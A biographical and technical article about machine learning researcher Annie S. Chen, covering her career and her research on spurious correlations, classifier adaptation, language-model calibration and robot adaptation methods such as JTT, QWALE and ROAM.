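# Annie S. Chen: career and research on distribution shift, robustness and robot adaptation

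## Education, positions and collaborators

Annie S. Chen is a machine learning and robotics researcher at Google DeepMind. She earned her PhD in computer science at Stanford University under Chelsea Finn, a specialist in robot learning. Most of Chen's papers are about models that perform worse, sometimes much worse, when people use them in situations that differ from their training data. She has worked on this problem for image classifiers, which can rely on misleading patterns in that data, and for robots, which encounter objects and terrain they weren't prepared for.

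On her homepage, Chen says she is a research scientist and recently completed her doctorate, but she does not give the dissertation's title or date. She must have finished after July 2025, since her CV from that month still listed the degree as in progress (Chen, 2025). Parada (2026) named her as a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, dated July 30, 2026. The team makes models that turn camera images and plain-language instructions into motor commands. Its 2026 model was the first in the series to control a humanoid robot's whole body rather than only the upper body. Parada thanks well over a hundred people by name without describing their individual contributions, so Chen's role in the project is not clear from the acknowledgments.

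### From number theory to robots

Chen's first paper, "Index Divisibility in Dynamical Sequences and Cyclic Orbits Modulo p", was in pure mathematics. She wrote it with T. Alden Gassert and Katherine Stange, and the *New York Journal of Mathematics* published it in 2017, the year she entered Stanford as an undergraduate. It is about sequences produced by applying one function repeatedly. For example, starting from 0 and repeatedly squaring and adding 1 gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677. "Index divisibility" in the title refers to the question of when a term's position in such a sequence divides the term. In this example, 2 divides the second term, 2, but 3 does not divide the third term, 5.

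Her early research at Stanford was in mathematics. In the summer of 2018, in a program for undergraduate mathematicians, she worked with Felipe Hernandez on how quickly the distributions of certain random quantities approach a bell curve. A paper on limit theorems that she wrote with three others won an outstanding-poster award at the Joint Mathematics Meetings the following January. By then she was also a research assistant in Emma Brunskill's AI for Human Impact Lab, her first post in AI. In September 2019 she moved to the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to work with Finn, who had joined the Stanford faculty that year and whose group was new.

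She finished a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science in June 2021. Three of her machine learning papers came out that year, before she began her doctorate. Two were about robot learning, and the third introduced Just Train Twice, a way to train classifiers to perform well on the kinds of examples they would otherwise get wrong.

From June 2021 to January 2022, Chen worked in Google's Brain Robotics group, where Pete Florence and Andy Zeng mentored her. She studied action-conditioned visual dynamics models, which use the current camera image and a proposed robot movement to predict what the camera will show after the movement. A robot can use these predictions to compare several movements before trying any of them.

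Chen began her PhD in September 2021, partway through the internship. By 2025 she described its goal as advancing the "capabilities and reliability of foundation models", which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. She named three ways to do this: learning by trial and error, better selection of training data, and reasoning when the model is used.

From September 2024 to March 2025 she worked full time at Google DeepMind in London on ways for robot models to improve themselves. Her hosts, Philemon Brakel and Dushyant Rao, co-wrote a paper with her about robots that stall in the middle of a task. Seven of her nine co-authors on that paper, including Brakel and Rao, are also named with her in Parada's acknowledgments, so her time in London probably led to her present job, though Chen does not describe how she came to it.

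### Fellowships and awards

Chen held a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation from 2021 to 2024 and a Superalignment Fellowship from OpenAI for 2024 to 2025. The OpenAI fellowship was part of *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program the company ran with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to fund technical research on making superhuman AI systems that are safe and reliably act as people intend.

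OpenAI argued for the program by pointing to a limit of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers now use to train language models. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and further training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. This works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI said it might stop working if a superhuman model wrote a million lines of very complicated code, because human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run. The company therefore wanted research on whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor, how to read a model's internal workings, and how AI systems could help people check the output of other AI systems. It also listed several secondary topics, including honesty and adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs designed to fool a model.

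Graduate students each received $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI told applicants that it expected fellows to email a brief progress update every quarter and make their results public at the end. Applicants did not need experience in alignment. Applications closed on February 18, 2024, according to a notice from Northwestern University.

Chen mentions the fellowship on her homepage and in her CV but does not name the project she proposed for it. One paper from the period, on language models whose confidence RLHF had distorted, is related to OpenAI's concerns, but Chen does not connect it with the fellowship.

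Chen received an honorable mention in the Computing Research Association's undergraduate researcher awards in December 2020 and was a finalist for a doctoral fellowship from the trading firm Citadel in 2024. Her paper Just Train Twice earned a long talk (top 3%) at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. Project and Probe, her paper on adapting classifiers with little data, was a spotlight (top 5%) at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. Voltron, her paper on a system that uses language to help robots learn from images, was a finalist for best paper at Robotics: Science and Systems in 2023.

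### Finn's laboratory and Chen's co-authors

Finn's group at Stanford is the IRIS lab, short for Intelligence through Robotic Interaction at Scale. Its members study how robots and other agents can develop broadly intelligent behavior through learning and interaction. Finn came to Stanford after a doctorate at Berkeley on "learning to learn". She worked part-time at Google until 2024, the year she co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The biography for her conference talk *How to Train for Test-Time Adaptation* (Finn, 2025) describes her work on teaching robots to see and move in a single learning process, and on inferring people's goals from their behavior. Test-time adaptation means adjusting a model while it is in use.

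Another of Finn's projects is even closer to Chen's research. Finn's proposal, described on Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page, concerns models that are brittle when correlations in their training data no longer hold. Finn thinks people cope better partly because a teacher can correct their mistakes, and she hypothesizes that combining ordinary training data with similar corrective information could make models more robust. Chen has pursued a related idea in her own work, treating a model's failures as information about how to improve it.

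Finn co-authored at least 16 of the 21 papers and preprints in Chen's 2025 CV. Chen's other regular collaborators each worked with her mostly on one subject. Yoonho Lee co-authored six of them, mainly on adapting classifiers. Lee and Chen were equal first authors of Project and Probe and of a paper on surgical fine-tuning, which retrains only some of a network's layers. Suraj Nair worked with her on early robot learning research, first on exploration and learning from videos of people, and later on Voltron, whose first author was Siddharth Karamcheti.

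Chen and Finn wrote the first single-life reinforcement learning paper with Archit Sharma, another doctoral student in Finn's lab, and Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley. In that setting, a robot or simulated agent has one continuous attempt at a task, without human intervention. Levine also worked with Chen on adapting classifiers, so he is one of the few people besides Finn who worked on both halves of her research.

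Chen's work on robustness involved a second Stanford group, led by Percy Liang. Liang co-wrote Just Train Twice with Aditi Raghunathan, Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa from his group, and Chen shared first authorship with Evan Liu and Behzad Haghgoo. Liang and Ananya Kumar, also from the group, then worked on surgical fine-tuning. Several of Chen's collaborators have since moved to industry, and the Stanford IRIS lab's *Lab Members* page lists Nair at the Toyota Research Institute and Sharma at Google DeepMind.

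Chen lists four undergraduates she mentored between 2022 and 2025: Govind Chada, Johnathan Xie, Alec Lessing and Andy Tang. Each shared first authorship with her on at least one paper, which suggests that they did a substantial part of the work. For about three years she also helped run a Stanford program that matched computer science undergraduates with graduate mentors and aimed to draw in more students from underrepresented minorities. In spring 2025 she was a course assistant for Stanford's deep reinforcement learning class.

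Two other researchers have similar names. One is Annie Y. Chen of the City University of New York. The Chen described here publishes as Annie S. Chen, and the paper index ML Anthology lists her work under that name. The other is Annie Xie, who is easier to confuse with her because Xie also did a PhD in Finn's lab, also works at Google DeepMind, and co-wrote the paper on stalling robots. Parada's acknowledgments list the two names next to each other.

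### Public statements on reliability and safety

On her homepage, Chen says she aims to develop principled methods to advance the "capabilities and reliability of intelligent agents in the physical world". She is interested in systems that improve themselves by using their own experience as "information-rich probes" of their weaknesses. In her account, this applies to both robots and classifiers, and an agent's record of what went wrong can guide the choice of training data, the next round of exploration, or a change of strategy during a task.

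Chen gave an invited talk at Citadel in April 2024 on robustness and adaptation methods for reliable deployment, and another at Google DeepMind that December on more robust and generalizable robot learning. In June 2025 she and Finn gave a joint invited talk at a computer vision conference on the further training of large robot models.

Chen has also worked on the reliability of language models, with Johnathan Xie, Lee, Eric Mitchell and Finn. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. RLHF often makes calibration worse. The group's method, Adaptive Temperature Scaling, corrects the model's confidence after training while keeping the performance gains from RLHF. This makes it easier for users to tell which answers need checking.

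Chen also co-authored "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models", a 2021 report from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The report has many authors, with Rishi Bommasani listed first and Liang last. Her CV lists her as a co-author but doesn't specify a chapter, so the report's judgments about risk are poor evidence of her own. Neither her homepage nor her CV contains a statement on AI risk.

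### Terms in her research

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A person who learned to drive on dry roads and later has to drive on snow faces a similar change. Researchers call data *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike anything in the training set.

A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but does not determine it. For example, a student may notice that the longest option on a teacher's multiple-choice tests is usually correct, and score well by choosing it until another teacher writes the test.

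*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is the standard training method, which adjusts a model to minimize its average error over the training examples. Given n examples, each an input xᵢ with a correct answer yᵢ, training looks for the model f that minimizes (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. Because rare kinds of example contribute little to this average, a model trained this way can still do badly on them.

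*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller dataset.

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A commuter does something similar when she tries different routes and sticks with the ones that get her to work early. Her *policy* is the rule she uses to choose what to do, such as cycling when it is dry and taking the bus when it rains. For a robot, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and other sensor readings and outputs movements.

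A *value function* estimates how much reward a policy will collect from a given state onward. The commuter uses one when she checks the clock at the bus stop and judges how likely she is to arrive on time if she carries on as usual. A *Q-function* also takes the next action into account, so she can use it to compare waiting for the bus with walking.

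## Classifiers misled by spurious correlations, and how to adapt them

A classifier can be right most of the time and still fail on one kind of example. Waterbirds, a standard test for this problem, consists of images of birds cut out of one photo collection and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a classifier can do well by relying mostly on the background.

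Bird type and background together give four groups: waterbirds on water, landbirds on land, waterbirds on land, and landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four. In *Just Train Twice*, by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), a classifier trained with ERM had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 72.6%, for waterbirds on land.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) attacks the problem directly. Instead of the average loss over all the training examples, it minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

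max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over the n_g examples in group g.

A rare group then counts as much as a common one. But someone has to label the group of every training example. For a collection of online comments, annotators would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a first model's mistakes in place of those labels. It has three steps:

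1. Train a classifier with ERM for a limited time. On Waterbirds this meant 60 passes through the training data.
2. Collect all the training examples that this first classifier gets wrong. They form the error set.
3. Train a second classifier with ERM on a dataset that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.

The first classifier needs to make mistakes on examples where the easy pattern, the background, doesn't hold. It does so after limited training, when it has learned that pattern but not the exceptions. With much more training it would memorize the exceptions too, and the error set could end up empty. On Waterbirds, final accuracy was high when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 passes and dropped when it was much shorter or longer. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), which proposes a later method for the same problem, describes this as tuning JTT's settings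 to make the first model biased.

At the rates Liu and colleagues measured, 1,000 typical training images include 12 waterbirds on land. The first classifier gets 87.5% of these wrong, or about 10.5. These errors make up 19.1% of the error set, so the whole set has about 55 images. With λ = 100, the second training set has 100 copies of each of those 55 images and one copy of each of the other 945, for a total of 6,445. About 1,050 of these are waterbirds on land, which raises their share from 1.2% to about 16%.

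The same calculation for all four groups gives these approximate figures:

| Group | Images per 1,000 | Images in error set | Share of second training set | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 12 | 10.5 | 16% | 72.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 39 | 15 | 23% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 218 | 29 | 48% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on land | 731 | 1 | 13% | 99.3% |

About half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first classifier misses these images because only 23% of the training data are waterbirds. Repeating them helped, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when the researchers removed them from the error set. The particular images in the set hardly mattered, as accuracy was still 86% after the researchers replaced each one with a random image from the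 same group. JTT therefore seems to work mostly by changing the balance between groups, and much less by finding especially instructive images.

Liu and colleagues tested JTT on three other datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the worst group is blond men, who are rare in the training data. In MultiNLI a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading hint of contradiction. In CivilComments it looks for toxic comments, and mentions of some demographic groups are misleading in the same way. Worst-group accuracies were:

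| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, though on MultiNLI it closed only about half. But average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. On CivilComments, balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as group DRO, so JTT's result there is less impressive than it looks.

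An older method, CVaR DRO, also focuses on difficult examples without group labels, but it keeps recalculating which examples are difficult. It reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds. When Liu and colleagues made JTT refresh its error set every 10 passes, JTT's score fell to 77.1%. Keeping the set fixed or nearly fixed therefore seems important, though they had no theory of why.

### How far JTT depends on group labels

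JTT trains both classifiers without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used group labels to choose its settings, including λ and the length of the first stage. They trained versions with different settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, held back from training, in which every example had a group label.

When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Both figures are below ERM's in the table above, although that comparison is a little unfair because the researchers had used group labels to tune ERM too. But JTT also does worse than ERM when neither uses group labels. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, report 73.2% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CelebA for ERM without them. JTT's training procedure needs no group labels, but the results that made it attractive depended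 on using them to choose the settings.

The method can work with few labels. On Waterbirds, it reached 86.9% accuracy with a validation set of 119 images, but 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough. However, someone must know which spurious correlation to look for before labeling the images, which Liu and colleagues acknowledged may be difficult in real applications.

Other researchers have pointed out the same weakness. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) limited their main comparison to methods that explicitly use group labels, partly because many supposedly label-free methods still need them for validation or choosing settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classifies JTT as supervised by validation group labels rather than unsupervised.

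The validation data can also make tuning unrealistically easy. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, argue that the original papers in this field, including JTT's, often chose their settings on data with plenty of minority examples and so overestimated how robust their methods would be in practice. In Waterbirds, for example, only 5% of the waterbirds in the training set are on land, compared with half of those in the validation set. When Delzer and Bender kept the spurious correlation in their own validation data, they had too few minority examples to choose settings reliably. They tested group DRO and other methods but not JTT, so this is indirect evidence against JTT. The result is still worrying because JTT has two more settings to tune than ERM.

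### Later comparisons

More recent papers mostly use JTT as a baseline, and it usually ranks below newer methods. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists results on all four of JTT's original datasets, and JTT scores below both group DRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR) on each. DFR trains a network with ERM, then retrains only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. It reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Like JTT, DFR needs group labels only for validation data, but it uses those examples for training as well as for choosing settings. Someone who has these labels would probably do better with DFR.

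Luo and colleagues also rank JTT below DFR and group DRO, along with two other methods that use validation group labels. Their own method, SAGE, reached 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA without group labels, higher than JTT's scores with them. SAGE sorts the training images into clusters, trains an image generator to make more examples of the rare ones, and retrains the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of generated images. In both rankings, JTT's scores on its original datasets are the same as those from 2021, so they probably don't come from new tests. The rankings do show that other researchers have since found better methods.

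Broader benchmarks raise doubts about this whole family of methods. *Change is Hard* (2023) covered 12 datasets and found that the leading methods helped only with shifts involving spurious correlations or class imbalance. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 19 algorithms, including JTT, on text classification where a document's source, such as the hospital that wrote a clinical note, predicts its label in training but not in use. Balancing the training data to remove that correlation was still a strong baseline, though it requires knowing the source of each document.

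### Surgical fine-tuning

JTT aims for a single classifier that handles all the groups. If a few labeled examples from the new conditions are available, researchers can instead fine-tune the classifier on them. People often retrain the whole network or only its last few layers. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that the best part to retrain depends on what has changed. Their method, surgical fine-tuning, updates one block of neighboring layers and freezes the rest.

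An image classifier's early layers respond to local detail, and its last layer turns the resulting features into a label. If new images are blurred or noisy but the objects and their labels are the same, the early layers need to change while the later ones can stay as they are. If the images are the same but the labels have changed, the features are still good and only the last layer has to change. Lee and colleagues created an extreme case of this by reversing the numbers of ten image classes, so that class 0 became class 9, class 1 became class 8, and so on.

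Adapting the last layer also suits Waterbirds and CelebA. A network trained with ERM can have useful features for the bird but still give too much weight to the background, which helps explain why DFR works. When the target data contained new varieties of familiar classes, such as different vegetables, changing the middle of the network worked best.

The researchers also tried two datasets with shifts that arise naturally. Camelyon17 has medical images from different hospitals, where differences such as lighting affect the input. FMoW has satellite images of buildings and land use from different regions and years. Accuracy on the target data was:

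| Part of the network updated | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Everything | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Embedding layer (the first) only | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| Last three blocks only | 87.5% | 44.9% |

The best choice for one dataset was a poor one for the other. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different training algorithm, AdamW, but the differences were smaller.

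Fine-tuning only part of a network can work better than fine-tuning all of it when the target dataset is small. Full fine-tuning could in principle find the same solution, but many solutions fit a small dataset, and it can settle on one that loses some of what the network learned from the source data.

Lee and colleagues proved three results about this for two-layer networks. If the new inputs are a reversible linear distortion of the old ones, a new first layer can undo the distortion exactly, but changing only the last layer may not be enough. If the correct outputs are instead all multiplied by some number, a new last layer can reverse that, but changing only the first may not be enough. The third result is that, with a small target dataset, there are cases where tuning only the first layer brings the error to zero but full fine-tuning never does at any point in training. In these cases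 the new inputs vary in ways that the source inputs did not. Full fine-tuning changes both layers to fit them, and the altered last layer then gives wrong answers on kinds of input missing from the small dataset. The proof shows that such cases exist in a very simple network without the nonlinear steps of a real one, but not how common they are.

Updating the whole network was much riskier when the model had to adapt to a stream of unlabeled images. On corrupted versions of ImageNet, a large photo collection, accuracy without adaptation was 46.5%. Updating only the first block raised accuracy to 49.0%, while updating the whole network reduced it to 1.8%.

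The method requires someone to choose the block. Testing every block takes a separate training run for each, so Lee and colleagues looked for an automatic rule. Their best rule divides the size of each layer's gradient, which measures how strongly the new data push its weights to change, by the size of the weights themselves. Layers with a higher ratio learn faster. This rule beat full fine-tuning on five of seven datasets and tied with it on Waterbirds and CelebA. Trying every block and keeping the best did better than the rule on six of the seven, with 86.2% against 82.2% on CelebA.

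Gradients may be an unreliable guide to which layers of a model to repair. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) originally proposed using them for this purpose in large language models, but a later version withdrew most of that proposal after a more exhaustive comparison. The later version suggested that gradients on a model's failures may identify layers that are dangerous to modify, and warned that outperforming a few randomly chosen layers is weak evidence for a selection method.

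Other researchers have taken up selective tuning for much larger models. *LinguaMap* (2026) applied it to two language models, the larger with 32 billion parameters, to keep their answers in the intended language. It usually updates only the last layers, where language-specific behavior emerges, which fits the earlier finding about changes on the output side. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) is closer to the original question because it examines whether different changes, such as new lighting or a reworded instruction, require adapting different parts of a robot-control model. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) applies what it calls "surgical fine-tuning" to a model with 120 billion parameters, but it uses the term for an update that changes only the intended behavior, so its results do not test Lee and Chen's method.

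### Adapting with very little new data

Even one layer can have too many parameters to learn from a handful of examples. In *Project and Probe*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023) reduce the number in two steps, starting with a pretrained network that turns each image into a long list of numbers. First, they use the plentiful source data to find a small set of features that each help predict the label, keeping each new feature at right angles to the earlier ones so that it doesn't repeat them. Then they use the target data to learn how much weight to give each feature. Keeping fewer features makes the result less sensitive to which few examples are available, but risks discarding one that the new conditions require, so larger shifts call for more features. With two labeled images per class on FMoW, the method reached 28.7%, compared with 24.0% for training a last layer on all the original features.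 The researchers also used additional labeled target data to choose the settings, so the full procedure used more than two labeled images per class.

*Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces COSMOS, which needs no labeled target data and is based on the idea that spurious correlations are sometimes useful. On Waterbirds, an ERM classifier is better than JTT on the two common groups and worse on the two rare ones. COSMOS therefore keeps both classifiers, sorts the unlabeled test images into clusters, and uses whichever classifier is more confident on each cluster. Across test sets with different mixes of the groups, its accuracy on Waterbirds averaged 91.7%, against 90.7% for JTT and 87.2% for ERM. On text, the clusters did not match the real groups, and COSMOS did no better than averaging the classifiers' outputs. The researchers say it should not be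 used where the shortcut is a protected attribute such as race or gender. In another experiment, they gave COSMOS six JTT classifiers with different settings, and the one it picked most often was the best or nearly the best for each test group. COSMOS might therefore make it possible to tune JTT without group labels for the validation data, although they tried this only on Waterbirds.

### Repairing a language model's confidence

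COSMOS works only if a classifier's confidence is reliable, and in language models RLHF often makes it less so. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a small extra network to set a separate scaling factor for each token, or piece of text, that the model predicts. The network learns to raise confidence where the model's first choice is correct and to spread the probability evenly where it is wrong. It scales all the candidates for a token equally, so their ranking stays the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Llama-2-7b-Chat from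 0.298 to 0.125, while a single temperature cut it only to 0.270. Accuracy was 47.4% in every case.

Two years earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had reported more promising results with a single temperature. A fixed value of 2.5 largely repaired one RLHF model across several tests, though the paper cautioned that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature could not fix. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that a temperature fitted to one dataset often fails on another, and propose adjusting the model itself during training. Xie and colleagues had partly addressed this problem by fitting their network to general instructions unrelated to the test questions. Jin and colleagues compared their approach with a single temperature but not with the adaptive version, so it is unclear whether theirs works better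 than the adaptive one.

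## Robots that must succeed in one attempt

Each action a robot takes changes the situation it faces next, so its mistakes carry over, whereas a classifier's error on one image doesn't affect the next. A robot wedged behind a table stays there until it finds a way out or someone moves it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a robot over many episodes. After each one, successful or not, someone moves the robot back to a starting state, or the simulation returns to one, which researchers call a reset. The aim is a policy that can do the task repeatedly, and the agent may fail thousands of times during training.

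In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) proposed a different test called single-life reinforcement learning. The agent must complete a task once, in one long trial, without resets or human help. Their example is a robot that must retrieve an object from a collapsed building. It may have experience in the building from before the disaster, but none with the rubble.

The agent starts with recorded experience from a source environment. It then acts in a target environment, where the task and the reward are the same but something else is new, such as the physics or the starting position. It tries to maximize

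J = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ),

where R(sₜ) is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average of this sum over many trials, but here there is only one. If the agent gets 1 point for finishing and nothing before that, finishing at step T gives J = γᵀ, so it should finish as soon as possible. It also gets no feedback along the way.

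### Why fine-tuning goes wrong

Training a policy and a value function in the source environment and continuing to train them during the single attempt is the obvious approach, but it can fail because a value function is reliable only for states similar to those in its training data. In other states, its estimates can be much too high, which leads the policy to steer the robot toward those states.

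A reset limits the effect of poor estimates by returning the agent to familiar states. Without one, the agent can drift further into unfamiliar states, where the estimates are even worse. If the only reward comes at the end, the agent gets no reward for turning back.

In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a point has to move from (0, 0) to (100, 0) while a wind that was absent from the source environment pushes it sideways. Fine-tuning with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded in only one of ten runs. In the run the researchers plotted, the point drifted away from familiar states and did not recover.

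### QWALE

Chen and her co-authors' method, Q-weighted adversarial learning (QWALE), rewards the agent for returning to states that are both familiar and useful. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy to imitate demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's current behavior. The policy gets more reward when the discriminator misclassifies its behavior as a demonstration.

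In a single life, the past data may be a mixture of good and bad attempts. Imitating all of it equally could send the agent back toward the start as easily as toward the goal. QWALE therefore gives some past states more weight than others. At each step:

1. The agent acts, and the algorithm stores the result.
2. The discriminator trains on past states and on states from the current attempt. Each past state has weight exp(Q − b), where Q is the original Q-function's estimate for that state and b is the estimate for the agent's latest state.
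3. The agent's reward becomes r − log(1 − q), where r is the task reward and q is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the current state comes from the past data.
4. SAC updates the policy and the value function using this new reward.

A state with q = 0.9 earns a bonus of 2.3, while one with q = 0.1 earns 0.1. QWALE rescales the Q-values to lie between 0 and 1, so the best past state can have at most e, or about 2.7, times the weight of the worst, which is a fairly mild preference. QWALE also uses the original Q-function mainly to rank past states, where the function's estimates should be most reliable.

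The researchers tested QWALE on four simulated tasks, with ten runs per task and up to 200,000 steps per run. The past data came from partly trained policies. The table compares QWALE with SAC fine-tuning and with GAIL-s, a version of GAIL whose discriminator takes states but not actions as input.

| Task | What was new | QWALE | GAIL-s | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug to its goal | The mug's starting position | 9 | 8 | 7 |
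| Move a point to its goal | Sideways wind | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Run forward on two legs | Hurdles | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Close a microwave and a cabinet | Both open at once | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Total successes out of 40 | | 35 | 26 | 19 |

With only ten runs per task, the difference between 9 and 8 on the mug task means little. The advantage over SAC is clearest with the wind and the hurdles. Even with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, SAC finished only 15 of the 40 runs. The agents needed an incentive to return to familiar states more than they needed to explore.

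Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. They modified the simulated runner so that it could get back up, with difficulty, after flipping over. This assumption rules out falling down a stairwell, breaking a motor or dropping something fragile, which are some of the main dangers in a collapsed building. QWALE has no way to detect an irreversible mistake in advance.

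It can also be slow. At 20 actions per second, 200,000 steps would take almost three hours. The researchers tested it only in simulation and gave every method a policy and value function already trained in the source environment.

### ROAM

A robot may be able to adapt much faster by choosing among behaviors it has already learned. *Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, posted in 2023 and published in 2025) introduced Robust Autonomous Modulation (ROAM), which gives a robot dog several separately trained behaviors, such as walking normally and limping with one joint frozen. Each behavior has its own policy and value function.

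A robot that uses whichever behavior has the highest value in its current state may choose badly, because the values may be too high in unfamiliar states, as they were in single-life fine-tuning. For example, a walking policy that has only used four healthy legs may have a high value even when one leg is damaged.

ROAM therefore retrains the value functions before deployment, with an extra classification loss. For a state s from the training data of behavior j, the loss is

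−log [exp(Vⱼ(s)) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ(s))],

where Vₖ(s) is the value of behavior k in that state. Minimizing it raises the value of the behavior that visited the state and lowers the values of the others. The usual value-function loss remains, with weight 1 − β against β for the new one, so the values must still predict reward. During the attempt, ROAM draws a behavior at every timestep, with probability proportional to exp(V).

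Here is an invented example with two behaviors, in a state that the robot has met only while limping:

| | Value of walking | Value of limping | Chance of choosing limping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 10 | 9 | 27% |
| After retraining | 6 | 9 | 95% |

The values in the actual experiments were much larger. In simulations with frozen joints, retraining reduced the average value of behaviors in unfamiliar states from 746 to 543 but left it at about 779 in familiar ones. A gap of 10 makes the higher-valued behavior about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, so the random draw probably almost always picked the behavior with the highest value.

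Chen and her co-authors proved that, if β is large enough, a behavior that rarely visited a state will not have a higher value there than one that visited it often. The proof assumes that the robot can learn an exact value for every state. It also does not cover states that none of the behaviors visited often, which may be common in a truly new situation.

Another concern is that ROAM might choose a familiar behavior over a suitable one. To test this, the researchers cut the data for the most suitable behavior from 40,000 steps to 5,000. ROAM still chose it 53% of the time, down from 78%, and needed only slightly more steps to finish.

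They then tried ROAM on a Go1, a robot dog made by Unitree. It had five behaviors, all learned in the real world: normal walking, and one for each leg with a frozen joint. They compared it with normal walking alone and with a learned selector, a classifier that identifies which behavior's training data the current state most resembles. Each method had three trials per task, with these average times:

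| Task | ROAM | Learned selector | Walking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull 6.2 kg of luggage | 25.7 s | 42.7 s | 45.3 s |
| Pull a changing load | 24.3 s | 28.3 s | 32 s |
| Walk with roller skates on the front feet | 27.3 s | 62.3 s | Never finished |

When the luggage was tied to one back leg, ROAM often chose the behavior it had learned with a joint frozen on that leg, so the other three legs did the pulling. On roller skates it still averaged one fall or readjustment per trial, compared with 2.7 for the learned selector. Three trials are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the four-second advantage with the changing load, but the roller-skate result is more convincing.

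ROAM can also fine-tune the behaviors during the attempt, but most of its advantage comes from selecting them. An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method, gave these average numbers of steps in simulation:

| Method | Changing friction | Freezing joints |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a single policy | 8,089 | 3,797 |
| Selecting behaviors only | 1,268 | 1,565 |
| Selecting and fine-tuning | 1,018 | 1,199 |

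Selection alone provided 96% of the improvement with changing friction and 86% with freezing joints, and the rest is within the margin of error. As with surgical fine-tuning, having less to learn helped because data was limited, and choosing among a few behaviors is much easier than adjusting a whole network. But the robot still needs a useful behavior to choose, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some situations may be too different from anything in its repertoire.

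### Other work on adapting during an attempt

Other researchers have adopted the term "single-life". *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) uses it when discussing ways to learn a task in one continuous deployment. More recent methods work around unreliable value functions in different ways.

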